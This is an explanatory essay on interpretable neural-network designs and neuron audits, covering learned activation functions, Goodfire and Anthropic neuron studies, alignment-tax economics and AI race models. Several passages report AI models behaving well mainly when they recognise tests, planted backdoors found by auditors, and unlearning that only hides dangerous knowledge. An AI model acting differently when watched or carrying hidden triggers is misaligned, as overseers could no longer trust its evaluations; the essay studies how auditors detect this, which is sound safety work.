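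The share of 0.876 also counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of an output comes from concepts whose meaning people chose in advance. A model could score well even if most of its information passed through the unlabelled ones. In a smaller test model, the team tried removing the residual, which automatically raises the share to 1. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ended at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

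As a more practical test, the team tried to control the model through its concepts. They added a concept's vector to the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After pre-training, this method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the less common concepts never became active. Having a vector for each concept therefore wasn't enough to make the model controllable. Training the model specifically to respond to such changes then raised the scores to 1.25 for concept presence and 1.06 for quality.

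The main limitation for an auditor is that everything before the module is an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make every neuron understandable. If Steerling gave a user false information, the module might show that the concept of medicine contributed to the answer, but it would not show the calculation that led to the falsehood or whether an earlier layer had represented the truth.

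### Testbeds or products

Korznikov and colleagues present the Sparse Transformer mainly as a testbed for interpretability research. When researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to a standard model, they can't check whether it has found the right features, because nobody knows which features the model uses. In the Sparse Transformer, each feed-forward output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Researchers can test an interpretability method by withholding these vectors and counting how many it recovers.

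They did this with two methods. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's output from that same output, and a transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's vectors matched the true ones more closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 against 0.47, where 1 means an identical direction. A transcoder has the same form as the sparse layer, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still did better when the researchers changed its sparsity rule.

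They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. One mixed neurons for body parts, time expressions and verbs after "they". This reproduces polysemantic neurons under controlled conditions, with a record of what went into each one.

The interpretability tax hardly matters for this research because the models are tiny. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were likewise developed further by their inventors as tools for scientific research. The benefit to frontier safety is indirect and depends on whether methods that work on the testbed models also work on standard ones. They may not, since a model forced to use eight neurons at a time could organise its features quite differently from one that isn't.

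Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that methods applied after training are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training makes a model's internal features correspond to human concepts. The company already offers its interpretable model, Steerling, to users through a product called Clarity, which is a counterexample to the view that such models belong in the laboratory. Madsen and colleagues believe their scaling results make an interpretable frontier model feasible, though they describe Steerling more as evidence for a research programme than as a finished system.

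Guide Labs has shown that models designed to be interpretable can be deployed, and SoLU had already matched standard models at 50 billion parameters. The more serious doubt is whether the interpretable part of a model includes whatever makes it dangerous. SoLU may have hidden some features, and Steerling can also rely on unlabelled concepts and its residual. The Sparse Transformer has the best evidence here because its neurons account for everything its feed-forward layers do, but it is the furthest from a useful product. A sensible next step would be to deliberately train a dangerous behaviour into a sparse model large enough to learn it, then have auditors try to find it.

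Each design's developers measured its interpretability with a different test, so the designs can't be ranked fairly. Learned activation functions have no comparable score. A small experiment could provide one by comparing two small models, one with per-neuron curves and one without, because the test with GPT-4o-mini needs only about a hundred neurons from each. In one version of the test, the describing model could see the curves. If they didn't improve its guesses, they would be unlikely to help a human auditor.

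Learned curves might also work better combined with sparsity, because sparse neurons seem to mix far fewer features. If a neuron responded only to expressions of anger, its curve would show how its output changes from mild annoyance to fury. But most of the interpretability would come from the sparsity, and the developer would first have to accept the drawbacks of making the model sparse.

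## Reading standard models after training

A developer can avoid all these drawbacks by training a standard model and studying it afterwards. For several years this looked very difficult, because the neurons of standard models seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and at Anthropic published evidence that most neurons in recent models are easier to understand than the field had believed. If they are right, the problem that learned activation functions are meant to solve is smaller than it seemed.

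### Automated descriptions

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to study one by one. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project that used a stronger language model to describe them:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and record how strongly each neuron responds to each token.
2. Show the stronger model the passages that activate a neuron most, and ask for a short description.
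3. Give the stronger model only this description, and have it guess the neuron's response to each token of some new passages.
4. Compare the guesses with the real responses.

According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. A low score can mean that the neuron mixes concepts or that the description is poor. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that methods that write a description in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts. They had a group of AI agents write the descriptions instead.

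Recording the activity takes little compute. Gerstner and Schütze ran a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20 million tokens, which takes roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or five minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. Describing the neurons is more expensive. If the describing model processed 5,000 tokens per neuron at $1 per million tokens, covering all 3.4 million neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Apertus would cost about $17,000. Agents that ran experiments on every neuron might use a hundred times as many tokens, which would cost $1.7 million. Training Apertus would cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so using the agents would add 14%. That is a substantial sum, but the developer would pay it once and the model would still run at full speed. Auditors can also share the results. In November 2026 the public website Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons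 from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

### Sparse autoencoders

When individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features spread over several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (September 2026) gives a simple example in which each pair of neurons has a single meaning, though no individual neuron does: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

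An autoencoder turns a layer's activity x into a longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df

Training adjusts E, b and D to make the following quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to explain each token with only a few of them. In the example, the "cat" feature could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If x is (1, 1, 0), "cat" is 1, and the corresponding formulas for "chair" and "bread" give 0. But if a cat and a chair appear together, x is (2, 1, 1), and "bread" is 1 although there is no bread.

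The compute an autoencoder needs grows with its number of features. An autoencoder with a million features for one layer of Apertus would have about 16 billion weights. Training one for each of the 80 layers on 10 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, or 1.3% of the compute used to train Apertus. Monitoring a single layer would require applying its matrix E, which would add about 12% to the model's arithmetic. Applying the matrices for all 80 layers would take more than nine times as much arithmetic as the model itself.

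The results have also disappointed many researchers. By 2024 and 2025, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, different teams that mapped the same model were getting different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to logically unrelated text. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, and the usual summary scores often do not distinguish the resulting features from those of a trained network. Similarly, untrained networks passed the spline KAN audit's test of nonlinearity.

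Developers have still found autoencoders useful in safety assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes a search for features whose response to tests meant to provoke bad behaviour had grown stronger during training. Several of these features concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, which its answers alone might not have shown. This work required no change to the model's design.

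### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. For this, researchers trace circuits, usually in four steps:

1. Express the activity in each layer as a set of features.
2. For one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
3. Delete the weak connections, which leaves a graph small enough to study.
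4. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (March 2025) describes one of Anthropic's discoveries with this method. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before Claude began the next line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

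However, Anthropic said at the time that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the graphs captured only part of the computation. Better AI agents should speed up this work, but they can't recover what the graphs leave out.

Researchers may not need autoencoders for circuit tracing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the graphs directly from neurons and found that the circuits were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids training autoencoders and removes a source of error, because neurons are part of the model, while autoencoder features only approximate it.

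### Cammarata's audit

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it.

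Cammarata calls the usual cause of such mixtures recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it first detected. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined two unrelated things.

The language-model figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Using AI tools for much of the work, Cammarata's team examined what activated each neuron and judged whether the strong activations had a common theme. Qwen3 has gated layers, so its neurons can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and the audit treated each sign, called a pole, separately. The team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4%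 remain unexplained.

Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons would. A neuron that detects legal language when positive and cooking terms when negative has two clean poles, though they detect unrelated things. Even if a neuron counted as clean whenever both its poles were clean, 90% of poles being clean would mean only 81% of neurons were, assuming the poles are independent.

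The audit of GPT-2 XL avoids this problem because the model's neurons use GELU, which never outputs less than about −0.17, so each neuron has only one pole worth examining. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7% in 2023. The margin of error from sampling 500 neurons is about four percentage points. But in 2023 a description had to predict more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, while the new audit tested whether the neuron had one main meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the debate, also points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

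### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

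Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates the difficulty with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. The example is meant to support Cammarata, but with enough effort, people or AI agents can find a common theme in almost any list. The theme is convincing only if it predicts new cases, such as the neuron responding to Italian shoes but not to French ones.

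Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Weak activations tend to involve more topics, though often related ones. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions were errors by the auditing tool, which looked only at earlier text and missed that the neuron was predicting the word "boat". Cammarata considers the exact score unimportant and included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number. The more important question for Cammarata is why several things share a neuron. In a revision on 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata clarified that the famous neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

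This reply is reasonable for a scientist who wants to know how networks learn, but it is less helpful to an auditor. "V shapes" may correctly describe the neuron, yet if a later layer uses that neuron to recognise cars, the auditor needs to know that too.

Nanda also objects that an account of single neurons may be incomplete. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd illustration, in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks are harmless separately but together form part of a plan to take over the world. Accurate descriptions of both neurons could still give no warning of the plan. Cammarata believes that understanding accumulates, because each neuron an auditor understands limits what its neighbours could be doing. This is plausible, but Cammarata calls the hope that it will be enough highly speculative.

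### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and emphasizes prediction more than the essay did.

Tigges and colleagues began by switching off weak activations. For each token, the router chooses experts with 4,096 neurons in total per layer. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This is fairly large by a developer's standards, though they consider it modest. In the tests of xIELU at 1.1 billion parameters, the whole improvement over SwiGLU was 1.3%. The weak activations therefore improve the model's predictions somewhat, and a description that ignores them will miss this contribution.

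Next, they traced the circuits around each neuron and grouped its activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Rare modes deserve attention in a safety audit because a dangerous behaviour may also be rare.

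Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A model that saw only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
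- A model could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results answer part of the complaint about loose criteria, since a vague description wouldn't allow such predictions. But a judge with 95% accuracy can still produce many false positives when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge wrongly classifies 5% of both active and inactive passages. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would probably flag the right one and about 50 wrong ones. Passages that resemble the neuron's topic would also be harder to reject than random text.

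A group that posts on LessWrong as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
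|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take a person more than three days at one neuron per second. So even when every neuron has a good description, much remains to be explained, although circuits for particular tasks can be much smaller.

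The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, they found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. They haven't yet tested whether 90% of poles have one main job, though they plan to.

### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same vector w to the token's vector, multiplied by its activation, which can be positive or negative. Its contribution therefore always lies along one line, even when the inputs that activate it vary widely.

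To interpret w, they used a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how it works. Researchers nudge the token's vector in one layer and measure how the vector in the final layer moves. The average over many texts gives a matrix J for that layer. If U is the model's output matrix, then

scores = UJw

estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. If "John", "Johnny" and "Jon" get the highest scores, the neuron probably promotes the name John.

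One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has a simple meaning in both cases, but someone who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic, because passwords and Gospels have nothing in common. An automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

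Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to follow a concept from layer to layer. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of these to make the model get a fact wrong. But most of the neurons involved stood for concepts related to the fact.

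This 1% and Cammarata's 90% can't be compared, because one describes what neurons add and the other what activates them. The J-lens can also mislead. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that a lens could score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas. Shone and Dunlap reduced this risk by switching neurons off and moving their outputs, which directly tests whether the neurons have the expected effect. An auditor would still have to find out why a neuron was active, because a neuron that promotes "yes" has the same effect whether the model is agreeing to translate a poem or to help with a cyberattack.

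In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published the same day, Shone and Dunlap tried to use neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had put into the model, including backdoors, which cause bad behaviour only after a particular trigger.

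They also studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The neurons helped them find that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. No experiment on learned activation curves has produced comparable evidence. The closest is the RAFT experiment, in which fine-tuning visibly changed the top layer's curve, but freezing the curves hardly affected the scores.

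### Four sign combinations

The activation function still affects how easily researchers can interpret a finished model. A SwiGLU neuron outputs Swish(g)·v, where g is its gate input and v its second input. Four examples show what the signs do:

| Gate input g | Second input v | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

A positive output can come from two positive inputs or two negative inputs, and the two cases may occur in completely different kinds of text. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so outputs with a negative gate input are usually small, and a list of the neuron's strongest activations will mostly leave them out.

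GLUScope shows the four sign combinations of a neuron's gate input and second input separately. Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". Based on the neuron's weights, they expected mostly positive outputs, but in 67.7% of cases the gate input was positive and the second input negative, so the output was negative. In these cases the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", with no obvious connection to "again". They found no pattern when the second input was positive.

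The neuron made sense only when both inputs were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In those cases, it activated most strongly where "again" was already a likely next word, for example after "once", and made "again" more likely still. A tool that recorded only the largest positive outputs would have shown the confusing cases, and the researchers would probably have concluded that the neuron had no clear function.

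The "again" neuron complicates the idea of a neuron pole because its positive pole contains both the confusing case with two positive inputs and the clear case with two negative ones. An audit of strong activations could classify this pole as unexplained, or describe only one of its uses. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring their model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the case with two negative inputs, which suggests that this case matters beyond one unusual neuron.

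Replacing the fixed Swish curve with a learned one wouldn't remove these combinations, because the gate causes them. Removing the gate would, and doing so doesn't require a learned function. Huang and Schlag's ungated ReLU² model was slightly faster than their SwiGLU model and had a lower loss, so at least at 1.1 billion parameters, a developer could have made the neurons simpler to study without hurting performance.

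### What learned curves would have to add

If Goodfire and Anthropic are broadly right, a developer has little reason to use special neurons, because AI agents can already describe and test what the neurons of standard models do. The agents can also improve without anyone retraining the model. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 does support one part of the case for built-in interpretability, because design changes made a large difference in that model. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. But engineers had developed these ordinary changes to help deep networks learn, and interpretability was a side effect.

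If the critics are right, descriptions of ordinary neurons are missing something, and a learned curve would have to supply it. But a curve describes a single neuron, so it can't explain how neurons work together. It also doesn't show which inputs made the neuron active.

Learned curves might help with weak activations. If a neuron's curve were exactly zero over a wide range, an auditor could ignore every pre-activation in that range without the 2.9% rise in loss that Goodfire's cut caused. But training would have to produce these flat stretches, and the learned functions in the largest models don't have them. xIELU's U shape gives each neuron more behaviour to describe, and PolyNorm makes neurons depend on each other, so they are harder to test one at a time.

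Learned activation functions also leave attention unchanged, although attention performs much of a transformer's computation. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers feed-forward layers already fairly sparse and tractable, and expects attention to need a different method. A developer who paid for learned activation functions would therefore be clarifying the part of the model that researchers already understand best.

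## Who would adopt learned units, and what cost they would accept

The developers who put learned activation functions into large models did so to improve performance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list xIELU among the changes they made to stabilise large-scale training, and Motif Technologies wanted specialised experts and fewer extreme values. Neither team gives safety as a reason.

No developer appears to have chosen a learned activation function for safety. Anthropic designed SoLU for interpretability, but its curve is fixed, and Guide Labs kept ordinary neurons in Steerling. Using a learned function for safety may mean accepting a slower or worse model, whereas a team that only wants better performance can drop any function that has those effects.

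### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system, one that reliably does what people intend, rather than an unaligned one. The interpretability tax is one part of it. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara count developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes reducing the tax from finding ways to pay it, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate. For learned activation functions, a better kernel would reduce the tax, and a rule that bound every developer would make it easier to pay.

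Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the finished model worse, a development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is a delay before release. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra compute a model needs in use to make up for its lost quality. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

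Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. The fish chatbot with rational functions took 23% longer to generate a reply than the GELU version, so it would exceed that level without better code.

The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Customers wanted the more aligned model because it was more useful. xIELU may also have a negative tax, since it improved the loss with little slowdown. But nobody has shown that xIELU makes a model safer, whereas instruction training improved alignment as its designers intended.

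### When rivals drop a safety measure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

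Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The teams stop cutting when these effects balance:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose full safety. With three teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. If two of the teams merged, the safety level would rise to 0.75.

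The same reasoning shows when a team would adopt one particular safety measure. Suppose the measure raises the chance that the team's AI works by Δ and lowers the team's score in the race by t. A team that adopts it alone gains about Δ/n, because the measure helps only if that team wins. It loses about (t/μ)·s·e, because it wins less often. It therefore adopts the measure if

Δ/n > (t/μ)·s·e

If three teams have s = 0.9 and e = 0.5, a team that alone adopts a measure adding one percentage point of safety gains 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. If the measure lowers the team's capability by 0.5% of the capability range μ, the loss is about 0.0023, so the measure spreads. If it lowers capability by 2% of μ, the loss is 0.009 and the team drops it. But if all three teams accepted the 2% reduction together, nobody would fall behind and each would gain about 0.0067, which is the argument for a common rule.

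Nobody has measured Δ for learned activation functions. If Δ is zero, a team in this model will accept no loss of performance, but it will still adopt a function that improves performance (negative t). This fits developers' motives so far.

Other research on AI races also suggests that safety measures are hard to sustain when they take extra compute or time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the alignment tax as a burden of this kind and argues that the United States and China are rationally minimising it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A developer trying to catch up is therefore unlikely to be the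 first to adopt a slower design.

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety advances at a speed g, given as a share of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the level that is safe, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the disaster rate is constant above that level, keeping pace with safety is at least as profitable for both firms as racing when

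disaster rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If α − β is 0.2 a year and g is 0.5, the disaster rate has to be at least 10% a year. If a better way of understanding models raised g to 0.6, 8% would be enough. Interpretability that sped up safety research could therefore make restraint easier, but it would not guarantee it, because at intermediate levels of risk the firms may settle into either racing or pacing.

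Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. A pledge to use interpretable neurons would have a similar problem. Rivals can't see which activation functions a closed model uses, so someone with access to the model would have to check.

### $750 million or $20 million

The 286-million-parameter rational model processes 290,000 tokens per second against 508,000, so the same training takes 1.75 times as much GPU time. At that ratio, a $1 billion run would cost an extra $750 million. A developer with a fixed budget might instead wait for more compute. If available compute doubles every nine months, the wait would be about seven months (9·log₂(1.75)).

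A 2% slowdown, like that of xIELU in its first tests, would add $20 million and cause a delay of about eight days.

These delays assume that progress has to wait until the lost compute is replaced. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months at full speed. The pace depends on the square root of research compute, and installed compute doubles every six months in the meantime. If a developer's effective research compute is divided by k, the takeoff lasts T months, where

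2^(T/12) = 1 + √k·(2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving research compute (k = 2) lengthens the takeoff only to 22.1 months. The same formula gives these results for the two slowdowns:

| Training time | Extra cost of a $1 billion run | Delay if progress waits for compute | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 times as long | $750 million | 7.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.02 times as long | $20 million | 8 days | 3 days |

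These figures are not forecasts, and the 18 months is Gan's assumption. The larger slowdown comes from a small model, and engineers could probably reduce it with better kernels and wider layers. But that model also had a worse loss, so matching the standard model's quality would cost more than $750 million. The 2% figure comes from a simple function with one curve per layer, and nobody has timed a large model with a separate curve for each neuron.

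A developer would also pay for any slowdown in serving the model, and that cost recurs with every token, while the cost of slower training is paid once. If serving customers costs $3 billion over a model's lifetime, a 10% slowdown in serving adds $300 million, even if training is no slower.

### Frontier laboratories

A frontier laboratory could afford $20 million for a real improvement in safety. The larger cost would be difficult to justify, even for a laboratory that cared a great deal about safety, because it could use the same compute in other ways. A design that trains at 57% of the normal speed wastes 43% of the training compute. In Gan's illustrative model, racing laboratories devote 5% of their compute to safety research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to 25% at every laboratory lowers the chance to 53.6%. Learned activation functions would have to compete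 with that use of compute, and they have no measured benefit so far.

Unusual components also create work for the people who run a model. Motif 3 has several non-standard parts besides PolyNorm, and Motif Technologies supplies its own build of the vLLM software for it. A laboratory with its own engineers can do this work, but it takes them away from other projects.

The leading laboratories rarely publish their models' activation functions, so some may already use learned ones for performance. None has publicly proposed them as a safety measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the clearest statement of the underlying goal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But the five principles he proposes for legislation are risk assessment, testing and auditing,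 embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier, and they don't include an interpretable architecture. Anthropic's recent neuron research also studies models with standard activation functions.

An agreement to slow down could make laboratories more willing to try slower designs. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower growth in capabilities and estimated that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter about it. If every laboratory had to wait before releasing a more capable model, a laboratory using a design that took longer to train would fall less far behind its rivals. Laboratories could also use some of the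 time to test whether such a design helps.

No binding agreement of this kind exists. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. In the same model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

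A safety practice can also spread through reputation. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance. Because a plot of a neuron's curve makes an attractive picture, companies might adopt learned activation functions to improve their reputations before anyone knew whether the functions worked.

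### Publicly funded projects

A publicly funded project such as Apertus doesn't depend on beating commercial rivals. Its developers also wanted outsiders to be able to check every step of their work, so they released their code, data-preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model. An interpretable architecture would suit their aims better than those of most companies.

The budget is much smaller, though. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the 70-billion-parameter model cost roughly $12 million. A 1.75-fold slowdown would have added 4.5 million GPU-hours, or $9 million, while a 2% slowdown would have added about $240,000.

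Such a project also has little room for experiments. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say their tight schedule kept them from testing more learning rates at full scale. They also considered a mixture-of-experts design and several ways to prevent extreme activations, but left them out because none was "derisked enough" in time. They would presumably apply the same standard to a separate learned curve for each neuron, which would have to work in smaller models first.

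Those smaller tests would be cheap. The 1.5-billion-parameter test of xIELU took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take 625 hours and cost $1,250 on a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Even if separate curves made training take 1.75 times as long, the run would cost less than $2,200, and comparing the interpretability of a hundred neurons from each model would add little. A public project could find out whether these curves help before spending millions of dollars on them.

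### Regulated industries and the law

Banks, insurers and hospitals often have to explain decisions to customers, patients or regulators. Learned curves can be useful to them in small models with named inputs. Alves and Vicente point to research on additive models, which add up a separate learned function of each input, as a case where such curves help people if the assumptions are clear. For example, a bank could calculate a credit score as

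score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in current job)

A plot of f₂ shows exactly how the score falls as debt rises, so the bank can tell a rejected applicant how many points their debt took off the score.

A frontier model that reads the same application has no input called "debt", so no single curve could give this explanation. A bank that wants a clear explanation would do better to use the small model for the decision and keep the language model for tasks such as summarising documents. Most companies in these industries also buy access to frontier models, so they can't choose the models' neurons. None is known to have asked a developer for learned activation functions.

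The law could create demand for learned units by requiring interpretable designs, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't prescribe a type of neuron. It requires high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring, to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Developers can try to meet these requirements with documentation, tests and tools that explain a finished model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues stress that Apertus complies with the Act's provisions on training data, which don't concern activation functions.

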